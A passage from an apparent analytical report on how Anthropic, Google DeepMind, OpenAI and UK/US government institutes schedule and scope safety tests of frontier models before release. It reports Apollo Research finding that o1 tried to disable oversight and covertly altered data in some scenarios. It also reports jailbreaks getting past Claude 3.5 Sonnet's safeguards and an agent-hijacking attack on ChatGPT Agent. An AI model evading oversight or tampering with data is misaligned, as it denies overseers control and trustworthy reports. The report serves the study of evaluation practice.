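Because the comparison is with the last fully assessed model, small changes add up. Three updates that each raise effective compute 1.6-fold together raise it 4.1-fold, so the third would trigger a full assessment even though none of them would on its own.

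In a full assessment, staff had to set out how each kind of harm could happen, test whether the model had the necessary skills, and show that realistic attackers could not get enough useful help from it. They had to test models without safety training, fine-tuned at least to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. They also had to forecast informally how much the results might rise with further training and elicitation before the next full assessment. Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment within about a month of the trigger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below the thresholds.

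Anthropic said in the change log that the three-month schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. It also replaced the sixfold margin with the informal forecasts, because the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure.

As a result, the released model could now differ more from the tested one. Anthropic could have released a model with 3.9 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed one, five months after that assessment, on the basis of the preliminary check alone. Without a stated margin, outsiders could not judge whether a fourfold increase in effective compute was small enough to be safe.

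### Was the 2024 wording weaker?

Critics objected to the word "routinely" because Anthropic did not say how often it would run the preliminary check, so the text set no firm deadline for the full assessment that might follow. One critic wanted Anthropic to promise a full assessment at least every six months. The employee who had commented on elicitation replied that the policy already said this. The critic accepted that Anthropic surely intended six months at most, but still wanted wording that outsiders could cite as a clear commitment.

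Another participant in the discussion defended the change. The old policy seemed to require staff to finish each round of tests within three months of the last, which is awkward when nobody knows how long thorough testing will take. The new policy sets when a full assessment should start.

One reader of Anthropic's announcement complained more broadly that judgement had replaced measurement. The company no longer fixed its tests in advance, the reader argued, and its chief executive, who has strong commercial reasons to release models, now had the decisive say. Another reader pointed out that the first policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that under the new one staff first had to make the case that a model was below the thresholds, which the chief executive could only accept or reject. The critic withdrew those two points but maintained that the policy had become weaker. Under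 the 2023 text, a model set off the autonomy warning if it passed half the tasks, whereas now the company decided through an internal process that it had largely not described.

The critics were right about the re-testing schedule. The new policy doubled the interval and made compliance harder to check, because "six months' worth" of accumulated improvements is less precise than a date. Anthropic could find and admit the three-day delay only because the first policy set a deadline. The new policy's tests were arguably stronger, because staff now had to argue that a model was safe instead of relying on a fixed set of tasks that might miss the danger.

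Anthropic kept the fourfold and six-month triggers through two revisions in 2025. The 31 March revision added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. The 14 May revision narrowed the group of insiders that Anthropic's security had to withstand.

### Six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes tests under version 2 on six snapshots, or checkpoints, of the model: an early one with little fine-tuning, two "helpful-only" versions without training to refuse harmful requests, two candidates for release, and the final model. Anthropic concluded that ASL-2 safeguards were sufficient for the final model.

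Some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomy, so no single checkpoint gave a reliable upper limit on the model's abilities. Tests of the helpful-only versions showed abilities that refusals might have hidden, while tests of the released model could reveal anything that the last stage of training had added. Two months later, OpenAI dropped its firm promise to test the released model. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to test models without safety mechanisms, but not the exact checkpoint it released.

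### Version 3: risk reports on a schedule

In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold of being able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it admitted that confidently ruling out this ability was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

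Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, under which it would publish a Risk Report every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, these reports would cover all publicly deployed models, as well as internal models that posed significant risks beyond those of the public ones.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) keeps this schedule. For each model it covers, a report must include tests of capabilities and behaviour, a description of the safeguards, and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. The policy does not say how recent the test results must be.

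New releases do not normally prompt a Risk Report. Anthropic will publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It will also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use, even one it never releases, poses significantly greater risks of misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or of automating research.

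Version 3.4 also introduced a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before a report appears. Anthropic wanted to make the reports thorough without adding very recent developments at short notice, much as it had wanted to avoid rushed tests in 2024. But if Anthropic releases a model one day after the coverage date, the report published about a month later can leave it out, and the next one may take another six months. The model could then be in use for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it, unless Anthropic considers it significantly more capable and publishes a separate analysis. A system card at launch may fill much of this gap, but the policy treats system cards as a separate practice.

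Under version 3.4, no increase in effective compute triggers a test, and Anthropic does not put a number on "significantly more capable". The fourfold figure in version 2 at least gave staff something to measure. The new wording could be stricter, because it could cover a sudden gain from post-training that a compute measure would miss, but that depends on how Anthropic judges each model.

The consequences of a worrying test result have also changed. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its precautions. Under version 3.4 it promises to delay development or release only in certain competitive situations, for example when it has a significant lead with a model that can automate AI research. It can still pause in other cases, but a test result alone no longer obliges it to. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried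 on, the least careful would set the pace.

### Google DeepMind's sixfold interval

Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the policy's 2026 rewrite, that the first version had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defined Critical Capability Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. These are the points at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra precautions.

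Google DeepMind was "aiming" to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned "early warning" tests with an adequate safety margin but did not say how large the margin would be. The margin would have to be more than sixfold, because at exactly sixfold, a model just below the warning point at one test could reach the critical level by the next. Anthropic's margin would therefore have been too small for Google DeepMind's interval.

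The second version, from February 2025, gives no figures for either interval. Google DeepMind intended to test its most powerful models "regularly" and to set each test's alert threshold low enough to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next round. It might test more often or move the threshold if progress was using up the margin between the threshold and the critical level. The principle is the same as in Anthropic's first policy, but outsiders cannot check how Google DeepMind applies it because neither the interval nor the margin is public.

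In the third version of its framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind tied its assessments to releases. It assesses a new frontier model before the first external deployment, and assesses later versions of that model if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better. This addresses updates more directly than a compute interval, but like OpenAI's rule on incremental updates, it depends on staff noticing the improvement first.

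### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, under the label "experimental". It said it used experimental releases to gather feedback before a full launch, and that it had already tested the model for safety. It did not publish the results until mid-April, about three weeks after the release, when it put out a model card, its equivalent of a system card.

The model also kept changing. Google released updated previews in May and early June before it made the model generally available on 17 June. According to the Gemini 2.5 technical report, outside safety testers worked on an early version of the Pro model to get findings sooner, and did not test the final one. Outside testing of GPT-4 had the same gap two years earlier, although Google, unlike OpenAI at that time, had a published framework for its own tests.

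In those internal tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any critical level, but it crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind responded by planning to test cyber abilities more often and speed up work on safeguards. The alert system thus worked without a fixed testing interval. However, the rules did not require outside testers to examine the final version, or require Google to publish its results before people could use an experimental version.

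### How often would the triggers fire?

The intervals are easier to compare in months than in multiples. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the time it takes to grow by a factor k is:

months = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a rule that requires re-testing after every 2x increase in effective compute would require it about every three months. A 4x rule would require it about every six months, and a 6x rule about every eight.

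These growth rates are assumptions, and others are just as reasonable. In a footnote to its 2024 policy, Anthropic used growth factors of 4.2 a year for compute and 2.8 for algorithms, or about 12 combined. It also included an informal estimate of 3 for post-training, which raises the combined factor to about 35. The table shows the number of months until each rule triggers a re-test.

| Assumed growth per year | 2x rule | 4x rule | 6x rule |
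|---|---|---|---|
| 12-fold (Anthropic's figures without post-training) | 3.4 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| 15-fold (the example above) | 3.1 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 35-fold (Anthropic's figures with post-training) | 2.3 | 4.7 | 6.0 |

At any of these rates, the three-month rules of 2023 and 2024 would usually have triggered a re-test before the 4x or 6x compute rule did, so a company could not have saved much effort by relaxing the compute rule alone. After Anthropic moved to a six-month interval, its time and compute rules would have triggered re-tests about equally often.

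Effective compute jumps when a developer trains a new model, so smooth growth is a simplification. If a training run ends with ten times the effective compute of the last tested model, a 4x rule requires a test when the run reaches four times the old level. The next test is due at sixteen times, which the run never reaches. The finished model therefore has 2.5 times the effective compute of the tested checkpoint, but the compute rule does not require testing it. Anthropic's sixfold margin would cover that difference. OpenAI avoided the problem in its 2023 announcement by adding a test at the end of the run.

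Post-training creates a larger blind spot. A developer might complete a full round of tests on 1 March, then fine-tune the model in April using 1% more training compute. The fine-tuning could improve the model as much as training it with five times the compute would have, a gain at the low end of the range that Davidson found for such techniques. The developer might then release the new version in early May.

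If the developer counts training compute, it has increased by a factor of 1.01, which doesn't trigger the 2x, 4x or 6x rule. A three-month rule requires tests on 1 June and a six-month rule on 1 September, both after the release. If the developer instead measures the gain in performance and converts it into compute, the increase is fivefold, which triggers the 2x and 4x rules but not the 6x rule.

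Anthropic's 2024 definition was based on performance, which could have helped. But the company planned to track effective compute during pre-training, before most of these gains appear. It acknowledged that it had no good way to measure the effect of fine-tuning, so it used calendar time. A rule tied to each release would be a simpler way to close this gap. The developer would run a short set of automated tests on every version before release, and a full round of testing if the scores had risen.

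### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A developer that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

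Testing frequency is a small part of the total, so a low total does not necessarily mean that a developer has a vague testing schedule. The most common gaps were that developers generally did not say in numbers how much risk they would accept, name the level of capability at which they would stop development, or search systematically for risks they had not thought of. Without such a stopping point, a developer that tests more often learns sooner that a model has become dangerous but is not committed to any response.

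On frequency itself, the texts differ in what they let an outsider check:

| Framework | Compute interval | Time interval | What prompts a new assessment otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 3 months | Nothing further |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | 4x | 6 months of accumulated improvements | The Responsible Scaling Officer's decision |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | A report every 3 to 6 months | A significantly more capable model |
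| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Nothing further |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | None | "Regularly" | Progress that uses up the safety margin |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None | None tied to updates | A new frontier model, or a material improvement to an existing one |

The grades date from December 2025, when Anthropic still had its fourfold and six-month triggers, so they do not reflect the policy rewrite two months later. The grades also measure only what developers wrote. Anthropic's first policy had the most exact schedule in the table, but the company ran some of its tests without basic elicitation techniques.

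## OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and o3: which version the safety tests covered

The beta of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was still in force when the company released o1 in December 2024 and o3-mini in January 2025. It required OpenAI to run tests with and without safeguards, but did not require it to test the exact version it released. OpenAI tested a near-final checkpoint of o1 for dangerous abilities and argued that the results also held for the released model. For o3-mini, it ran most of the tests on the released version. The version of o3 released in April 2025 did much worse than an early version on two well-known reasoning tests.

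### Two checkpoints of o1

o1 is a reasoning model, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem in a written "chain of thought" before answering. A preview version, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, and o1 itself followed on 5 December. In the system card published that day, OpenAI (2024) presented its results for dangerous abilities under the name "o1". One sentence ahead of those results explained that the tested model was a "near-final" version.

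Two weeks later, on 19 December, OpenAI revised the card to show which tests it had run on which version. It named two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release (OpenAI, 2024).

| Tests | Version of o1 |
|---|---|
| Refusals, known jailbreaks (prompts that get past refusals), repetition of training data, false statements, bias | Release version |
| Performance in different languages | Release version |
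| Safety of the chain of thought | Release version, though OpenAI describes using answers from o1-preview |
| Conflicts between the instructions of OpenAI, software developers and users | Not stated |
| External red teaming | Near-final checkpoint |
| METR's tests of autonomous work | "An earlier checkpoint" |
| Preparedness Framework tests: cyberattack, weapons, persuasion, autonomy | Near-final checkpoint, plus a research model without safeguards |
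| Tests by the US and UK AI safety institutes | "A version of the o1 model" |

OpenAI tested how the released model behaved with ordinary users and people trying known tricks, but the published results on how much it could help a serious attacker came from an earlier version.

The revised account is still not entirely clear. Red teamers used various snapshots between October and early December, so "near-final" is a simplification. OpenAI also wrote that an automatic monitor had flagged 0.17% of o1's responses as deceptive, but it described the responses as coming from o1-preview. On 17 December the company launched an improved o1, which the card does not cover.

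### Did the earlier results still hold?

OpenAI said the training between the two checkpoints made o1 better at following instructions and formatting answers correctly. It called these improvements incremental, noted that the base model was the same, and concluded that its earlier results still applied.

A model learns most of its facts in pre-training, so with an unchanged base model, o1 probably did not pick up much virology in its last weeks of development. The unchanged base model is weaker evidence that o1's skills stayed the same. OpenAI had taught o1 to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and a developer can do a great deal of this training without changing the base model.

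Better instruction-following can also raise a test score without adding any skill, if the earlier version failed tasks because it ignored instructions or used the wrong format. Roughly:

score = share of tasks the model has the skill to solve × share of those tasks it does not spoil through such mistakes

OpenAI's own results suggest that this mattered. In "capture the flag" contests, the model must break into a deliberately weak computer system and find hidden text. With 12 attempts at each task, the near-final o1 solved 13% of the university-level tasks, while the older o1-preview solved 25%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, which it later improved in o1. If mistakes in following instructions cost the near-final o1 half of the university-level tasks it could otherwise have solved, fixing them would have doubled its score to 26%. METR estimated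 that about 70% of the failures it saw in its earlier checkpoint were probably spurious, some because the model used its tools incorrectly.

The later training may therefore have raised o1's scores, but OpenAI's decision to release it would still be right if the gain was too small to reach the threshold. OpenAI had rated o1 low in cybersecurity, so that rating would have had to rise two levels, to high, to block the model's release under the beta. OpenAI had also rated o1-preview low, even though it scored higher than o1 on hacking tests.

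The margin was smaller for biological weapons, where OpenAI already rated o1 as medium risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI argued that the model did not enable non-experts to do so, because they would also need hands-on laboratory skills. Better formatting probably would not have given them those skills, but late training can noticeably improve a biology score. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about faulty laboratory procedures, OpenAI reported 74.5% for a near-final version of o1-preview and 81% for the final version. Human experts with access to a search engine score about 79%, so only the final version outscored them.

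OpenAI's argument is least convincing for tests of behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave o1 goals that conflicted with its developers' wishes to see whether it would pursue them covertly. When the instructions strongly urged o1 to achieve its goal, it tried to switch off its oversight in 5% of cases and secretly altered data in 19%. Without that urging, the rates were about 1% and 6%. These rates evidently depend on how the model responds to instructions, which the later training changed. The released model's rates could therefore have been higher or lower, even though it had the same base model.

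The decision to release o1 was probably sound, but OpenAI had no good basis for presenting the test scores as those of the released model. It could have re-run at least the automated tests, such as the hacking tasks, on the release version.

### Mowshowitz's criticism and an employee's reply

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that he had drafted a review of the card before realising that many of the results came from a different version. He had already refused to believe some of them, because o1 appeared no better than o1-preview at tasks where users found it much stronger. His main complaint was that OpenAI had published a safety assessment alongside o1 without making clear that the tests for dangerous abilities covered a weaker model. He also objected that OpenAI had not drawn out the model's full ability, and had published nothing on o1 pro, a more expensive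 version that spends more computation on each answer. He asked the company on 11 December which results applied to the released models, and had received no substantive answer two days later. OpenAI added its list of checkpoints on 19 December.

Mowshowitz also quotes public replies from an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. Roon confirmed that the tested checkpoint followed instructions less well than the released model, and wrote that the released model should do better on a set of machine-learning tasks. He explained that progress was so rapid that staff had to write more of these cards. He said the tests were meant "to certify that models are not dangerous" rather than to show off their abilities.

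This distinction has some merit. To certify a model, OpenAI only needs to show that it is below a threshold, and testing a slightly older version is enough if that version scores far enough below it. But a score that is too low, which would only undersell the product in an advertisement, could leave a danger undetected in a safety assessment. OpenAI described its results as a lower bound on what the model could do, and Mowshowitz pointed out that calling a model safe requires an upper bound. Roon's replies explain why the company tolerated out-of-date results, but they also confirm that those results understated what the newer version could do.

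Mowshowitz thought OpenAI might have rated o1's risk one level too low in some categories, but he said he would be surprised if it turned out to be high in any. He did not show that the model was dangerous. He also assumed that OpenAI had run the refusal tests on the older checkpoint and that METR had tested the final model, but OpenAI later reported the opposite. He had little information because OpenAI had not yet published its list.

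### o3-mini: most tests on the released model

OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model, on 31 January 2025. This time it identified the tested checkpoints from the start. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that it had run all tests on the launched version except these:

- a comparison in which red teamers rated answers from o3-mini, o1 and GPT-4o without knowing which model had written them
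- a jailbreak contest hosted by Gray Swan, an AI security company, from 4 January
- two persuasion tests that relied on human evaluation

All of these need people, and bringing people back in the last days before a launch is harder than re-running an automated test. This is a likely reason, though OpenAI didn't give it.

OpenAI again argued that the later training was incremental and the base model the same. This argument mattered much less than it had for o1, because the tests for cyberattack, weapons and autonomy now covered the released model. Both versions also had some testing against attacks. In the contest, attackers got past the near-final model in 3.6% of attempts, compared with 4.0% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for o1. OpenAI then tried known jailbreaks on the launched version, which resisted them about as well as its predecessor, o1-mini. This makes a large loss of resistance less likely,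 though it doesn't show how the launched version would have held up against new attacks. OpenAI's medium rating for persuasion still relied partly on the older checkpoint.

Testing the right version mattered more for o3-mini than for o1. o3-mini was the first model that OpenAI rated medium risk for autonomy, because it was better at programming and research engineering. Tests of a weaker checkpoint might have missed that improvement.

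OpenAI's "pre-mitigation" o3-mini was a separate research model trained to be helpful even with harmful requests, not the launched model with its safeguards removed. A comparison of the two therefore reflects differences in their post-training as well as the effect of the safeguards.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

OpenAI cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* on 11 April 2025. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

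According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns* (2025), testers were alarmed that OpenAI evaluated less advanced versions than the public received, or relied on an earlier model's abilities instead of testing the new one. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that were still in development. OpenAI had also reportedly fine-tuned only older, less capable models to look for misuse. The Decoder noted that, for o3-mini, the company had published a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o on a biology task but none for its newer models.

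OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no common standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

The complaint about checkpoints fits o1 well but is less fair to o3-mini, because OpenAI had tested the launched version of o3-mini for most of the dangerous abilities. The phrase "nearly identical" may accurately describe the training, but OpenAI did not publish both versions' scores on the dangerous-ability tests for o1, and its explanation of the hacking results suggests that small changes could matter. The reply about fine-tuning is weaker, because OpenAI had promised in the beta version of its framework to fine-tune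 models for each kind of misuse, and that promise was still in force whatever other developers did. Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published Version 2 of the framework, which loosened the promise.

The shorter schedule and the use of earlier checkpoints are connected, because a company in a hurry has little time to test the final version. For difficult manual tests, several weeks with an older version may well be more useful than a few days with the final one, as long as someone repeats the automated tests on the final version.

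### The preview and the release of o3

OpenAI presented an early version of o3 on 20 December 2024 and released o3 on 16 April 2025. Both versions have published scores on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath. These tests measure general reasoning and mathematics, not dangerous abilities, but the scores show how far results can shift between a preview and a released model.

ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles that are easy for people and were long hard for AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the o3 preview's results on a set of 100 unpublished puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports the released model's results on the same set.

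| Version | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per task | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per task, with about 172 times the computation | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |

At medium effort, the released model answered 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have reached only 60%. At high effort, it answered 37 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize warned against using this figure because the tasks that finished first tended to be easier. Depending on the missing answers, the full score could have been from about 30% to 93%.

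The puzzles were the same, so the drop must come from the model, the computing budget or both. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and product use. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public practice puzzles, but had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI. It also indicated that the released product did not offer the preview's level of computation.

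Nobody ran the released model on the preview's budget, so it isn't possible to say how much each change contributed. The preview gained only 12 points from about 172 times the computation. The released model also gained 12 points when moved from low to medium effort, a step that only about doubled the cost per task on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test. If a few more doublings had brought similar gains, the budget alone could explain the gap. The preview's training on similar puzzles could also explain a good part of it.

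FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems created by the research institute Epoch AI. In December, OpenAI reported a score of 25.2% for o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On 18 April, Epoch AI published a result of about 10% for the released model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that both the model and the test had changed since December. The amount of computation used had probably changed too. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had attributed the higher figure to aggressive use of computation during the test. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, which suggests that the amount of computation accounts for much of the difference.

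OpenAI had also commissioned 300 of the test's questions and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This unusual access makes the December figure harder to trust, though it doesn't mean OpenAI trained o3 on the questions.

The o3 results show that a released version can score lower than an earlier one. In a test for dangerous abilities, testing the earlier version would then overstate what the released one can do, which is the safer kind of error. But a low score at a product's normal settings doesn't show the most that users can get from it, because someone with enough money could run the released model hundreds of times on the same problem and pick the best answer. To interpret a safety result, readers need to know how much computing the test used as well as which checkpoint it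 covered.

When OpenAI announced Astra in September 2026, it gave some information about the budget. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that the announcement carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort" and that OpenAI acknowledged the tested models might differ slightly from the one in ChatGPT. Some experts suspected "benchmaxxing", in which a company re-runs tests under different conditions to get the highest score. This can make a product look better than most customers will find it. In a test for dangerous abilities, however, the highest score at any effort is the right one to report, because an attacker can also choose the best setting. The disclaimer does not specify which checkpoint produced each score.

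## Government testers: access to models before release

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests AI models, often before release. The British institute (AISI) started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note in its *Fourth progress report*. The American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also began as an AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Both get early access because developers agree to give it. The developers' public commitments don't specify which version the testers receive, how long they have to test it or whether the safeguards are on.

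### From pledges to agreements

In July 2023, seven leading American developers promised the White House they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. The companies could choose who did the testing, which version was tested and when. That November, at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary safety testing, as Silicon UK reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*.

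AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. The British and American institutes then agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. AISI's first published results, in May, came from testing models that were already public.

In June 2024 Anthropic said that AISI had tested a "near-final" Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its American counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that AISI probably had only shallow access. Anthropic had described techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing, but only as part of its own internal work, and according to the post it would have mentioned giving outsiders anything similar. This inference may be wrong, because it relies on what Anthropic didn't say. But the worry about shallow access is sound, because users will have more time and better methods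 than testers for getting past the refusals.

The American institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The institute said in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that it would receive "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed "pre-release testing of our future models", according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*.

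The agreements were firmer than the 2023 pledges because they named the tester and covered the period before release. But NIST did not announce a minimum access window, define a "major" model, or specify whether the institute would get the final checkpoint or a version without safeguards. On the announced terms, a developer could comply by supplying an unfinished version a few days before launch. The agreements also cover access after release, which is more useful for closing the gap between the tested and released versions because the institute can then test what the public has.

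### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The two institutes' first joint test covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The institutes shared their findings with Anthropic before the release and published them on 19 November. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the length of their access only as "a limited period".

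In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained how they spent that time. Staff first ran the tests on practice tasks and checked the results for faults in the set-up that might hold the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and the test environment, ran the full tests, and reviewed the results. In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. Software gave it a task and a set of tools, then carried out each action it proposed and showed it the outcome until the model finished or ran out of steps.

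The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. In biology, the model did worse than human experts on most kinds of multiple-choice research questions. With specialised software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. These were American results, as the British institute did not publish its biology findings.

The American testers tried jailbreaks that anyone could find online, and most of them got past the safeguards. The British testers, who also used their own jailbreaks, could routinely get past the safeguards too. Both institutes said this finding applied only to the version of the safeguards they had tested, and noted that a developer may have other protections outside the model.

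The institutes were less clear about which model they had tested. They described it as a "pre-deployment version" and wrote that an updated version might give different findings. Elsewhere in the same report, they called it by the name of the public release. Both descriptions can be correct if Anthropic made no further changes before launch, but the institutes did not say whether it had made any.

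### o1

In the second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, the tested version differed more from the released one, and the institutes were more open about the difference. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called the tested version "early", and it lacked the full set of safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version. The institutes did not test safeguards this time, and such a test would probably have revealed little about the released product.

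The early o1 also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. They ran the full tests, found remaining faults, went back to the practice tasks, and ran everything again. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a version better suited to tool use might have done better on many of the tests. The released o1, which OpenAI had trained further, may well have been such a version.

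The table gives the main results of both joint tests. The comparison models were those already on the market, such as GPT-4o and o1-preview.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" hacking challenges solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: average gain when improving machine-learning models (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
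| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

An "apprentice" challenge requires the skills of someone with one to three years' professional experience in cybersecurity. The table uses the 36% figure for o1 found in the detailed British results and NIST's summary, but the technical report's own summary of the cyber findings gives 46%.

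In the American hacking test, o1 had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. It solved 18 of the 40 challenges, four more than the best comparison model. The 18 included every challenge that any comparison model had solved, and three cryptography challenges that none of them had. On most other tests, o1 matched the comparison models or did worse. The faults in the early version may explain much of its weak result in software engineering, where an agent depends on its tools.

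The British testers said they could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time available. They had tried only one agent design. Most of their hacking challenges were at apprentice level or below, only two needed an expert's skills, and none were at the level of a well-equipped state. The results were good evidence that this version of o1, with this set-up, was not far ahead of existing models, but weaker evidence about what a determined user could get the released version to do.

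### How much did the scores move?

The December report on o1 also includes scores for the released version of the upgraded Sonnet, which the institutes used as a comparison model, so a rough before-and-after comparison is possible.

| Test | Pre-release Sonnet, November report | Released Sonnet, December report |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice hacking challenges | 36% | 46% |
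| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 49% or less |

The last figure is an upper limit, because 49% was the best score among all the comparison models. The scores in the first row differ by a single challenge, which could easily be chance. Those in the other two rows differ by eight points or more, in opposite directions.

Further training by Anthropic could have caused these changes, but so could differences in the agents, tasks or scoring between the two reports. The institutes warned in both reports that agent design affects the results. They had tuned their agents particularly for Sonnet in the first exercise and adapted them to o1 in the second. Either way, a government test of an earlier version seems to predict the released model's score only to within about ten points, which matters most when a model is close to a threshold.

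To separate the two causes, the institutes would have to run the same tests, with the same agents, on the pre-release and released versions. Automated tests would be easy to repeat once a model is public, and the August 2024 agreements provide for access after release. The institutes said in November that they planned more extensive tests of released models.

### Access in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites and software for a person. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes how CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. CAISI found two new security flaws, which at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about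 half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and pose as the user on websites where the user was logged in.

Here CAISI tested the product people were already using, so there was no checkpoint gap, but users had been exposed to the flaws by the time it found them. Early access still seems to have helped, because the team already knew the system when it attacked the final version. When the pre-release window is short, it is sensible for testers to spend it learning the system and to attack the final version after release.

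AISI's work moved towards how models behave. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on AISI's testing. In November 2025, AISI published tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The tests covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and what AISI called a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. AISI could read the Claude models' full chain of thought, but not GPT-5's.

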